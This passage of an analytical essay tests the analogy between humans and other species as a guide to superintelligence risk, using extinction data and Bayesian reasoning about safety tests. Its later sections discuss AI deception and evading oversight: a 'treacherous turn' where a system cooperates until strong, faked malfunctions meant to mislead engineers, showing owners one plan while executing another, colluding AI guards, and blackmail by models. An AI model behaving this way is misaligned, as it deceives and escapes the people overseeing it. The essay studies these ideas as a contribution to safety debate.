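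The distinction matters for step 3. Anyone who defines superintelligence as an outstanding ability to achieve goals has assumed that it would be powerful. If the term means only that it is much better than humans at mental work, it would still have to obtain money, machines and people's cooperation. It might get them by persuasion, as in Hinton's story about three-year-olds, or because companies found it profitable to hand them over. Vinding gives a good reason to expect power to shift gradually rather than to one machine overnight, but a weaker reason to expect that it won't shift at all, and he says his essay is no case for complacency.

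### Gorillas didn't design humans

If people build a superintelligence, they will choose how to train it, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. Edoardo Campanella, writing in the Taipei Times, notes this difference but doesn't find it comforting, since humans would be creating their rival on purpose. Bostrom accepts that building the machine gives humans an advantage. Developers can influence far more than the sparrows in his fable, who find the owl while it is small and can decide how to raise it but can't change the nature it was born with.

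This difference doesn't affect the dependence in step 3, but it could defeat step 4. A machine that decides our fate is much less frightening if we have decided what it cares about. People shaped another species in a similar way when they bred dogs from wolves, but people were the more intelligent species and could get rid of dogs that bit. A closer analogy to AI would be gorillas breeding humans for gentleness. The gorillas might end up with gentle humans, or with humans who had learned to act gently only while a gorilla was watching. Only experience with actual AI systems can show which result is more likely.

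Humans, unlike gorillas, also have a warning and could decide not to build the machine. This helps only if the people who want to build it can be persuaded or forced to stop.

### Would a superintelligence want power?

Yann LeCun has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He thinks evolution gave that wish to humans and some other social animals, and that a machine would lack it unless somebody built it in. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that being very good at this doesn't determine what the goal is.

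They are right about that, and Ngo partly agrees. He writes that humans succeeded because of a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as their intelligence. Step 1 leaves out this drive, so anyone who applies the step to AI must say what would replace it. Ngo also worries that his own arguments about the goals of AIs may portray them as too much like people.

But the farmers who harmed gorillas by clearing forest mostly wanted land, not dominance, and many of them probably never thought about gorillas at all. For step 4, it would be enough for a superintelligence to want something that humans were using.

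Russell gives the usual reason a machine would try to preserve itself, that a machine told to fetch coffee can't do it once somebody has switched it off. He adds that money, computing power and knowledge would also help with most goals. He expects a machine to go on acquiring such resources "without limit", which would bring it into conflict with humans.

The coffee example does not adequately support the words "without limit". A machine fetching one cup gains almost nothing from owning a second power station. It would want one only if its goal were open-ended, or if it cared about tiny increases in its chance of success. Most people have goals that more money would serve, but very few try to take over a country, partly because they would probably fail and partly because they care about other things. A superintelligence would have less reason to fear failure, so whether it sought power would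 depend heavily on what else it cared about.

LeCun and Pinker can therefore fairly ask why anyone should expect an AI to have large, open-ended goals. The claim that it will is also the one Ngo finds least certain. He answers that many kinds of training reward pursuing goals, and that those goals will sometimes grow in scope when the AI meets new situations. Companies may also want AIs that can run a business or a research programme for years, and power would be much more useful to such an AI than to one that fetches coffee.

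### Hinton's mother and child

Hinton thinks AIs will want to stay alive and get more control. In August 2025, he told a conference in Las Vegas that AI companies should respond by giving their models "maternal instincts", according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (Rogelberg, 2025). He based this on a mother and her baby, which he described as the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

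IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that he made the comparison again in Tenerife in October 2026 and suggested that the commitment might last even if an AI could rewrite its own program. The reasoning is sound, within limits, because a mother who loves her child now would refuse a pill that stopped her from loving the child.

But the baby has limited control over its mother. If it cries and she doesn't come, it can do nothing more. Its life depends on her choices, as we would expect from step 3, and it survives because those choices usually favour it. Hinton's example is therefore an exception to step 4. It shows that dependence can turn out well, provided the stronger party cares about the weaker one.

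Mothers care because over millions of years those who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. AIs that neglected humans would face no such penalty, so developers would have to create the instinct through training. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has a reliable method for this. *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that building an AI with a healthy mother's attitude to us may not be a terrible idea, but that we are very far from being able to build one.

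The remedy would also deprive people of the autonomy that Russell's gorilla problem is about. A good mother takes the scissors away and decides when it is time for bed, but most children grow up and decide for themselves. People might live very well under a motherly superintelligence, but they might never get their autonomy back.

Hinton's challenge has other possible answers. In January 2025, the Guardian printed two letters replying to him under the title *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025), and Burt's brought up slavery and political oppression. Slaveholders used weapons and the law to control people who were just as intelligent as they were. Company directors often manage engineers who are cleverer than they are. These cases show that power doesn't always go to the more intelligent party, but they are weak evidence about superintelligence,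 because the gap in intelligence was small or nonexistent and because the engineers need their salaries.

### What ants would ask of humans

Even if developers could make a superintelligence do whatever humans wanted, humans would still have to tell it what they wanted. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks that this too might go badly. He imagines that ants could somehow decide what humans should care about, and tells the story through seven invented memoirs by humans who serve ants, each following a different plan.

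In the first memoir, humans do the jobs that ants understand. They build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when the ants start dying, the humans have no idea what to do. In the second, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters and have covered much of the land with anteater farms. They release the animals beside the colonies to spear them, and sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of a farm.

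In each of the next three memoirs, humans are limited by caution, and many ant colonies collapse from a deadly fungus. In one, humans may study the world but act only on the ants' usual tasks, so they identify the fungus and do nothing about it. In another, they may only pass on information, and they can't explain infection to an ant. In the third, they may act only in ways that ants recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but aren't allowed to use an antifungal drug.

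In the sixth, the ants have made the ant hill sacred, and humans fill the galaxy with laboratories and defences to protect it. The ants stay on Earth, although they might have liked to spread to other planets if this required only slightly different hills. The last memoir describes a council that works out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. After some controversy, the council has decided to accelerate a few ants to nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about whether ants would want this, because an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant.

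He doesn't offer the stories as a forecast. He assumes that humans would follow the ants' instructions, and he points out that ants and humans both evolved, while AI is our own creation. He also says that many researchers may really be worried about a more modest AI, such as one much faster than people or much better at engineering, and that their methods may suit it. But he thinks the approaches that are easiest to test today are less likely than others to work on a superintelligence.

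The memoirs support the claim that ants would miss great benefits better than the claim that they would die because of humans. Conitzer describes only the anteater farms as worse, in the ants' eyes, than having no humans around. The fungus would have killed colonies anyway, and in the sixth memoir the ants are safer than they have ever been. Someone who mainly fears extinction might gladly accept several of these outcomes.

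The comparison also depends on whether a superintelligence could explain its options to us. If Vinding is right about language and science, we could learn what the equivalent of an antifungal drug does and ask for it. Conitzer accepts that people could still contribute usefully to decisions if they could follow the explanation with enough effort and help. He isn't confident that they always could, and cites quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively after a century. Engineers nevertheless use quantum physics to design lasers and computer chips, so people can sometimes make good use of something they can't picture, which an ant couldn't do with a drug.

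## What the human record with other species shows

Conitzer's ant example is hypothetical, but people have a long record with real species, and anyone who argues by analogy with gorillas should also consider what happened to other species. Most named species still exist, but most of the very largest land animals are extinct. The record can therefore suggest a high or low starting estimate of the danger from superintelligent AI, depending on which species we count.

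### Extinctions since 1500

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the standard register of species in danger. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reported 172,620 assessed species, 48,646 of them at risk of extinction. Fräßdorf (2025), in *IUCN Red List 2025*, reports that the list classed 935 species, or about 0.5 per cent, as already extinct. By July 2026 the totals had risen to 175,909 species assessed and 49,505 (about 28 per cent) at risk, according to The Namibian's *Species’ ingenious survival strategies no match for human destruction*.

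The true number of extinctions is higher. NECCA's *IUCN Red List*, a page from Greece's conservation agency, says assessors have covered only around 7 per cent of described species. Some species also die out before anyone describes them. Fräßdorf (2026), in *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*, gives the example of mulgaras, small meat-eating marsupials from the Australian desert. The IUCN listed four mulgara species as extinct in July. Nobody had collected any of the four for at least 60 years, and biologists described three of them only in 2023.

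On the other hand, extinctions don't seem to be speeding up, though people often suppose they are. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 102 genera (groups of closely related species) had vanished since 1500, or 0.45 per cent of those the IUCN had assessed. About three-quarters of the lost genera lived only on islands, and the losses peaked around 1900. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, describes another study by Wiens and Saban, of 912 lost species, which also found a peak about a century ago.

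Wiens thinks conservation is one reason for the slowdown. But he and Saban warn against projecting past extinctions into the future. Rats, pigs and other animals that people brought to islands caused many of those extinctions, whereas most species now in danger live on continents and are losing their habitat. If the last five centuries are a poor guide to extinctions in the next one, they are surely a poorer guide to what a superintelligent AI would do.

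### The largest animals

Big animals did much worse, mostly before anyone kept records. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* counts 57 species of plant-eater, such as mammoths, that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 of the 57 survived the last 50,000 years. The magazine Cosmos reports that at least 161 species of large mammal disappeared over that time. The surviving species also declined. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the history of 139 of them from traces of past population sizes in their genomes, and estimates that the total number of large animals fell by 92 to 95 per cent.

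Scientists have argued for two centuries about whether people or the climate caused the extinction of mammoths and other large animals. No other wave of extinctions in the past 66 million years was so heavily concentrated on large animals. Hunting would explain that, because animals such as mammoths have few young, and even light hunting could kill them faster than they bred. The genomes of large animals also show population declines on every landmass between about 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of modern humans better than it fits changes in climate. Some researchers answer that archaeologists have found too little evidence of hunting to blame it for losses across whole continents. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* cites evidence that environmental change made species more vulnerable. The evidence that humans caused the extinctions now looks considerably stronger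 than the evidence that the climate did, though the two could have acted together.

This dispute matters for the species analogy because extinctions caused by a changing climate are not evidence about the danger of a more intelligent species. People wiped out 81 per cent of the largest plant-eaters if they caused all 46 extinctions, and 40 per cent if they caused half.

### How many animals are left

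A species can lose most of its members without appearing on any list of extinctions. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where much of the paper's team works, puts wild mammals at 60 million tonnes, about 5 per cent of the mass of all mammals. Wild marine mammals have lost about 70 per cent of their total mass since the 1850s, but only about 2 per cent of their species.

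Ecologists dispute the methods behind such estimates. Santini and colleagues used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) reject that figure as unreasonably high. Even if the true wild total were double the Weizmann figure, wild mammals would still make up only about a tenth of all mammals by weight.

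If the human population fell by 70 per cent, about 2.4 billion of today's eight billion people would remain, and our species would not count as extinct. The low rate of extinction is therefore less reassuring to anyone who wants more than the survival of the species.

Some gorilla populations have grown while others have shrunk. Surveys between 2015 and 2018 found 1,063 mountain gorillas. In the Virunga mountains, one of the two areas where they live, the count rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to 604 in 2016, with the help of armed guards, vets and money from tourists. Western lowland gorillas are far more numerous, at about 360,000 in 2013, but Strindberg and colleagues found in *Guns, germs, and trees* (2018) that hunting, disease and forest loss were reducing their numbers by 2.7 per cent a year. At that rate a population halves in about 25 years. Estimates for wild chimpanzees run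 from about 170,000 to more than 400,000. The IUCN classes all seven non-human great ape species as endangered or critically endangered.

Mountain and lowland gorillas are about equally intelligent, so the gap between them and humans can't explain why one population grew while the other shrank. Much of the difference came from what people nearby wanted and what other people paid for.

### How people did the harm

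Hunters wanted animals for their meat, eggs, ivory or feathers, while farmers and loggers wanted the land the animals lived on. The IUCN names farming and logging as the main threats to birds at risk of extinction, and 61 per cent of bird species now have falling populations.

In many other cases, people harmed a species without wanting anything from it. Parreys' thermal snail lived only in a warm lake in Romania. People pumped out so much groundwater that the lake almost dried up in 2014, and Fräßdorf records that the last captive snail died in 2016. Ships accidentally brought rats to islands, where they ate species that had never encountered rats. According to Senckenberg's *62% of Hydrothermal Vent Molluscs Now Threatened by Deep-Sea Mining* (2026), mining for metals could now wipe out most of the molluscs that live only around hot springs on the sea floor.

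The closest parallels to what a superintelligence might do to us are the cases where humans harmed other species by taking their land or as a side effect, since a machine could do either without hostility. Hunting, which may have killed off the mammoths, is a poor parallel because a superintelligence would have no use for human meat. People also kill some animals because they are dangerous, as farmers did with wolves. Humans who could switch a superintelligence off, or build a rival to it, might be dangerous to it too.

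### Why other species survived

Some species survived because they are useful to people, such as cattle, and honeybees, which people look after because crops need pollinating. Others survived because they lived where nobody went, but that protection can end once somebody finds a reason to go there, as it did for molluscs on the sea floor. Many more, including most beetles, survived because people could spare them without giving anything up, usually without thinking about them at all.

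Affection and law have saved other species. The green turtle has gone from endangered to "least concern", and its numbers have grown by about 28 per cent since the 1970s. Conservationists guarded nesting beaches, governments restricted the trade, and fishing crews fitted their nets with devices that let turtles escape. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, has recovered from about 300 animals in the late 1970s to between 2,000 and 3,000. But it occupies only 0.04 per cent of its original range, and Fräßdorf warns that it could quickly decline again if people stopped controlling cats and foxes.

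A species can also survive in large numbers while most of its members live badly. According to Our World in Data, poultry make up 71 per cent of all bird biomass. By the measures in this section chickens are very successful, but most of those raised for meat live for only a few weeks, usually in crowded sheds. Some kept animals do live well, and a pet cat probably has an easier life than a wild one. A superintelligence that found humans useful would have a reason to keep us alive, but not necessarily to let us live well.

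### Which share is the default?

Someone could use the share of species that humans have wiped out as a starting probability that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, but they would first have to choose which species to count. According to *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, at least 351 mammal species have died out in the past 126,000 years, 80 of them since 1500, and about 5,700 remain.

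| Species counted | Period | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all known species | Since 1500 | 912 of almost 2 million | 0.05% |
| Species on the Red List | Since 1500 | 935 of 172,620 | 0.5% |
| Mammals | Since 1500 | 80 of about 5,780 | 1.4% |
| Mammals | Past 126,000 years | 351 of about 6,050 | 6% |
| Plant-eaters of a tonne or more | Past 50,000 years | 46 of 57 | 81% |
| Great apes other than humans | Since 1500 | 0 of 7 | 0% |

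The highest share is more than a thousand times the lowest nonzero share. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*, and Scott Alexander's rival counts of inventions and of replaced human species are another example. Changing the outcome being counted matters as much as changing the class. If she asks what share of great ape species humans have put in danger, the answer changes from none to all.

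The gap between 81 and 1.4 per cent comes largely from the different lengths of time they cover. If 57 species faced a steady risk of extinction and 11 were left after 50,000 years, that risk would be about 0.3 per cent a century, which is about the same as the rate for all mammals since 1500. The risk to big animals wasn't steady, because many of them disappeared within a few thousand years of people's arrival. Any forecast for AI based on these shares would have to assume how quickly a superintelligence would act compared with humans.

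No single row of the table describes humans well. We are large and have few young, like mammoths, but we live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, unlike most of the species that died out on islands. Living widely and eating a varied diet have also helped rats thrive. Large numbers are some protection, but the passenger pigeon numbered in the billions in the nineteenth century and was extinct by 1914. The table also leaves out the Neanderthals and other human species that disappeared as ours spread, which were much more like us than the animals it lists. None of those animals could read the plans of the species that threatened them.

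Choosing a better row of the table wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that humans are the stronger species in every row. The table is therefore a sample of one on how a more intelligent species treats the rest. Its percentages reflect human appetites and human limits. If people had needed snail shells as much as they needed farmland, far more snails would be extinct, with no change in the intelligence of either snails or people. So none of the percentages is a sound default for AI. Their spread is still a reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of disaster or safety based on this record. In all the cases, the weaker species had little influence over the result, which supports the species analogy's claim of dependence.

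### Chimpanzees and ants

Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023 that humans could hunt down every chimpanzee but are glad that chimpanzees exist. He expects an AI whose goal is to understand the universe to find humans interesting in a similar way.

A species can have the power to exterminate another without using it, as humans have with chimpanzees. But chimpanzees are still endangered, mostly because of people who had nothing against them. Human curiosity has sometimes harmed them too. For decades scientists kept chimpanzees in laboratories and infected them with human diseases because they resemble us. A superintelligence that was curious about people might also want to experiment on them.

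Other optimists point to Jane Goodall, who spent most of her life studying and defending chimpanzees, as a sign that a sufficiently capable mind comes to care about weaker ones. Critics reply that leading mathematicians are not especially likely to be conservationists, and that most people would give up some of the chimpanzees' welfare for things they want more. The optimists answer that people have limited attention, whereas a superintelligence could look after many more things at once. Perhaps it could, but greater attention would only make caring easier, without giving the machine a reason to care.

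Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argues in her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade With Ants* that people don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning narrow pipes or carrying out surveillance, and we might give them sugar in return if we could explain the job. A superintelligence could talk to us, so she expects it to have opportunities for trade that we never had with ants.

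This is a good objection to the claim that a superintelligence would ignore us because we ignore ants, but it doesn't establish that trade would keep us alive. The stronger party gains from trade only while the weaker party's work is worth more than the food, land and energy it uses. People could give horses instructions, and for thousands of years fed them in return for work. Then engines got cheaper, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Humans could bargain, unlike horses, but someone would have to enforce the bargain if the stronger side preferred to take what it wanted.

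Trade is one kind of *mutualism*, in which both species gain. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because the wolves catch more rodents that way. Some optimists add *conflict avoidance*, as when swimmers keep away from jellyfish, and *indifference*, as with people and plankton. They argue that these three outcomes are far more common than extermination. They also say that greater ability would make cooperation and avoidance easier as well as killing, so we should expect the usual mixture of outcomes from AI.

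The mixture may change if greater ability reduces the effort of each option by different amounts. Suppose eliminating a nuisance takes 100 units of effort and avoiding it takes 10. If greater ability reduces these to 1 and 5, elimination becomes the easier choice. With other numbers, avoidance would become more attractive instead. Human history doesn't show which change to expect, because as people grew richer and more capable, they drove down the mass of wild mammals but also learned to rescue turtles.

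Indifference is the least reassuring of the three, although it describes our relations with most species. Plankton do well when people ignore them, but the Romanian snail died out because people used its water without considering the snail. A superintelligence that was indifferent to humans would therefore be safe only if it needed little of what we live on.

### Is conservation a peculiarly human motive?

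Yudkowsky and Soares think all comparisons with nature reserves are wishful thinking. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on their book's website, they describe the wish to preserve nature as a quirk of human psychology, and expect an AI to end up with strange desires instead. They add that people apply this wish unevenly, campaigning for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little notice. Many people would be happy to see malaria-carrying mosquitoes die out.

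Even an AI that wanted to preserve us might not preserve us as we are. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of flies whose larvae eat their way out of living animals. If people had the technology, they might alter the flies to give their victims an anaesthetic, or to lay their eggs in plants. An AI might likewise keep humans but remove things it disliked about us, such as loneliness or music.

Their main point also weakens some of their own side's evidence. If the wish to save pandas is a human quirk, so are the tastes for ivory and beef. Anyone who rejects the turtle example as evidence about AI for this reason should also reject much of the rest of the record, including the extinctions those tastes caused.

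Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people can destroy a species without knowing it exists, whereas protecting one, for example by putting guards on a beach, requires a decision. This is partly right, but most beetle species survived without anyone deciding to protect them. The reply works only for a superintelligence with the open-ended goals that LeCun and Pinker doubt, and the fate of animals is not evidence that it would have such goals.

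The wish to protect nature also might not stay confined to humans. Developers train language models on human writing, which includes a lot about saving whales, and Barnett and colleagues argue that even the misbehaviour of current models looks distinctly human. A superintelligence developed from such models might inherit some of our concern for weaker creatures, but it might also inherit our willingness to kill them for food.

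## Whether safe behaviour in weaker systems is evidence about stronger ones

People can study existing AI systems, whereas studying turtles can't show what a superintelligence would inherit from us. Existing systems mostly do what their users want, and people have been able to stop the ones that misbehaved. Optimists think this is good evidence about stronger systems. People who warn of catastrophe think it is weak evidence or none, because no system has yet been in a position to defeat humans.

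### "Cannot" and "would not"

An AI may do no harm because it can't or because it wouldn't even if it could, and only the second is a reason to trust a more capable system. Similarly, a teenager's record of never crashing the family car is a reason to lend it to him only if he has driven it before. Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), puts the dividing line at the point where an AI could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. Until then, the AI's limited abilities ensure that people survive, but afterwards their survival depends on how it makes choices.

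As a Lawfare article on their book points out, Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned about hypothetical systems that would plan far better than any human, not about any existing system. Safe behaviour in weaker systems therefore doesn't contradict their claim that stronger ones would be dangerous.

But weaker systems can do plenty of small harm. A coding assistant could delete its user's files, or lie about having run a test. If it does neither, that is because it isn't inclined to, at least in that situation. And if a system wanted power but didn't know how weak it was, it would presumably make some hopeless attempts to get it, and somebody would notice. The absence of such attempts is therefore evidence that it doesn't want power, unless it knew they would fail.

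### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines decades in which machines steadily improve. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes or a military drone fires at civilians, but the smarter versions crash less and hit fewer bystanders. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, and they have good data for it. A laboratory then tests a more general system in a sealed-off computing environment. The system cooperates more as it gets smarter, and eventually the researchers let it out and it destroys them.

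Bostrom uses the term *treacherous turn* for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and turns against its developers once it is strong enough. A friendly system would cooperate while weak, but so would a hostile one that could plan ahead, because its developers would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. Anyone who sees only the cooperation therefore can't tell whether the system is friendly or hostile.

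The turn can happen without a lie. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, explains that an agent may prefer trade and cooperation while it is too weak to take what it wants by force. A small country might keep a treaty for 50 years because it needs its neighbour's protection, then break it once it no longer needs that protection, without having planned this from the start.

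Bostrom also describes a stranger possibility, that an AI might not mind being switched off if it expected people to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in some interesting way, so that the engineers who examined it thought they had learned something and trusted their next system too much. An advanced planner could perhaps do this, but the idea is also a problem for those who, like Bostrom, warn that AI could be dangerous. If a hostile system might behave well or badly as part of a plan, then its behaviour is no evidence either way, and nobody can use today's misbehaviour as evidence of danger.

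### Trouble without deception

A system could also pass every test honestly and still become dangerous. In another of Bostrom's examples, developers give an AI the goal of making the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by answering his questions well, being pleasant and earning him money, and it gets better at all of these as its ability grows. Its goal stays the same, but it eventually becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would work better. Bostrom counts this as a treacherous turn too, but it needs a different remedy, because even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong until the AI thought of the electrodes.

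Engineers have met the same difficulty with simpler machines. Early steam engines pumped water and stayed in one place, so they didn't need brakes, and more tests of them couldn't have shown that a steam vehicle would. According to a popular story, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769 had no brakes and ran into a wall.

Some researchers make a similar argument about the length of tasks. A company that wants an AI to write novels whose characters develop can't check whether it has succeeded while the AI can write only a paragraph at a time. Similarly, an AI that drafts a business plan in a minute has shown only that it can write a sensible plan. If it ran the business for six months, it would have to decide how much profit to give up for safety, and it could show the owner one plan while carrying out another. The researchers conclude that methods that work on short tasks may fail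 on long ones. They are probably right about habits that short tasks never bring out, but short tasks do give an AI many opportunities to lie, so they can provide some evidence about its honesty.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, first posted in 2022, Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, makes a rough estimate of how many alignment problems would appear late. He considers a system that deliberately makes itself look better aligned than it is. If this problem appears at a typical point, about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear after it, when systems have already begun to hide things. This estimate is weak because it assumes that we know nothing else about the order. But the order still matters, because developers can find and fix the early problems by ordinary means.

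Researchers could also deliberately produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this would help only if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on a superintelligence. That is a demanding standard for safety research as a whole, though finding even one problem this way would leave fewer to worry about.

### The first critical try

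Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the *first critical try*, the first time anyone runs a system that would kill everybody if it were misaligned. He doesn't think the problem is insoluble, and says that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses space probes to illustrate the difficulty. NASA's engineers knew that nobody could repair the Viking 1 lander in person once it was on Mars, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The engineers had prepared for mistakes, but this one disabled the equipment they needed to correct it.

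NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during 11 months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had vacuum chambers, experience with earlier probes and an excellent knowledge of physics, but they could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on Earth.

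AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood a valve, and an AI system, unlike a valve, may behave differently when it is watched. Yudkowsky points out that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether she can be trusted with a billion, because she can work out which sum is worth stealing.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, complained that Yudkowsky often blurs two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything from earlier failures. Yudkowsky denies holding the second claim, and his 2022 essay for MIRI grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. One of his defenders says that what matters is whether they learn enough. This is a fair defence, but it makes the disagreement about how much people will learn about AI, and another commenter on the essay replied that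 stories about space probes can't establish that.

Carlsmith adds that a critical try isn't always frightening. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, since you couldn't learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People also succeed at some very hard things the first time. They landed on the Moon after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. So the argument needs the further premise that, for AI, no safe conditions are similar enough to the real ones.

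He also thinks people might be able to prevent any single AI from being able to take over, by keeping power spread out and defences strong. He is less hopeful about groups of AIs. People might need superintelligent guards to stop a superintelligent hacker, and the guards could join the hacker. A company could test its systems one at a time, correctly find that people could stop each one, and still release a group that nobody could stop.

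Some of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether an AI's first attempt to take over would also face the difficulty of having only one try. Both sides in a war get a single try, and one of them often wins. This is a good reason not to assume that having only one try means almost certain failure. But humans might have to win repeatedly, because if an attempt failed and people kept building AI, a later and more capable system could make another.

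### What a passed test is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a system's good conduct should reassure us. Suppose a researcher thinks a new system has a 50 per cent chance of becoming harmful once it is strong, and she tests it while it is still weak. A safe system passes 95 per cent of the time and fails only through ordinary mistakes.

If every harmful system is strategic, it behaves well for as long as it needs to and passes 95 per cent of the time, just as a safe system does. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of one, and the estimated risk stays at 50 per cent. If harmful systems are careless instead, and pass only 40 per cent of the time, a pass is about 2.4 times as likely from a safe system as from a harmful one, and the estimated risk falls to about 30 per cent.

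She probably doesn't know which kind of harmful system to expect. Suppose she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, and imagine 800 systems in the proportions she expects.

| Kind of system | Number | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Harmful and strategic | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Harmful and careless | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| All | 800 | 650 | 150 |

Of the 650 systems that pass, 270 are harmful, so a pass lowers the risk from 50 to about 42 per cent. But 190 of those 270, or about 70 per cent, are strategic, so the chance that her system is both harmful and strategic rises from 25 to 29 per cent. One person can therefore find a good record reassuring and another find it slightly worrying without either having miscalculated.

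Repeating the test would help only up to a point. Nearly all the careless systems would eventually fail, but the strategic ones would go on passing as often as the safe ones. With two safe systems for every strategic one, the risk would never fall below 33 per cent. She would need a different test that strategic systems fail more often than safe ones.

Her estimate also depends on what happens after a failure. Companies usually train a model that fails a safety test until it passes, rather than discarding it. All 800 systems would then end up passing, and the public would see the same spotless record whatever else the training changed. If it changed only their conduct in the test, half would still be harmful. If it fixed every harmful system that had failed, 270 of the 800, or about 34 per cent, would be harmful.

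### A rule for both sides

A failed test should alarm the researcher, because 130 of the 150 systems that fail are harmful, which puts the risk at about 87 per cent. Before the test, she expects an 81 per cent chance that the system will pass, lowering her estimate of the risk to 42 per cent, and a 19 per cent chance that it will fail, raising her estimate to 87 per cent. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 50 per cent, the same as her estimate before the test.

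The average of her possible estimates after the test, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal her starting estimate. If she expected the test to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now, without running the test. So if bad behaviour would raise the estimated risk, its absence must lower it. Under this *symmetry rule*, the two changes can differ in size. Here a failure adds about 37 percentage points and a pass removes about eight, because a pass is more than four times as likely. If she had expected only one system in a hundred to fail, and a failure would have added 40 points, a pass would remove only 0.4.

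Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail by current models as support for their theory, so they should be at least slightly reassured whenever a model has a good opportunity for blackmail and doesn't take it. They can call this reassurance tiny only if they expected blackmail to be rare. It would be inconsistent to let both good and bad behaviour raise the same estimate of danger, for example by treating rudeness as a sign of hostility and politeness as a sign of cunning.

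As the table shows, someone who worries only about strategic systems can treat a pass as slightly bad news. If she does, clumsy misbehaviour should reassure her on that point, because only 10 of the 150 systems that fail are strategic, or about 7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent before the test.

Optimists break the rule in the other direction. When a model misbehaves, they may say that the scenario was artificial, that the model was guessing what its user wanted, or that it had made a mistake. Any of these may be true. For example, when a model invents a quotation and insists it is real, some users call this an error and others a lie. But an optimist who would have found a harmless explanation for every possible failure can't count good behaviour as support for her view, because no result could have counted against it.

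An outcome isn't evidence about whether a system is friendly or hostile if it was bound to happen either way. A system that can't take over the world won't do so even if it is hostile, so the absence of a takeover shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether it is friendly. Refusing to help a user commit fraud can be evidence, because the system could have helped.

### Do current systems resemble the ones people fear?

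Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, objects to comparing weaker systems with stronger ones at all. He accepts the arguments that language models contain no hidden planner, and thinks companies could make them a thousand times larger without ending the world. But the systems people fear would pursue goals in the real world as cunningly as humans do. He thinks a system that can't plot in secret also can't invent whole new fields of science, so the limit that keeps it safe also keeps it from becoming a superintelligence, and companies are trying hard to remove that limit. He imagines a developer who makes one small improvement to the design, still thinks of the system as just a language model, and fails to notice that the reason for trusting it no longer applies.

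Ruthenis therefore puts the burden of proof on those who claim that the current approach leads to general AI. In a debate, that is a fair demand on anyone who argues that a superintelligence would behave well because chatbots do. But his own claim that the two kinds of system barely overlap is also strong and needs evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from the same line of research as the models he called basically safe. This counts against his view that such systems are harmless. It also makes evidence from current systems more relevant than he thought, because they now seem closer to the systems people fear.

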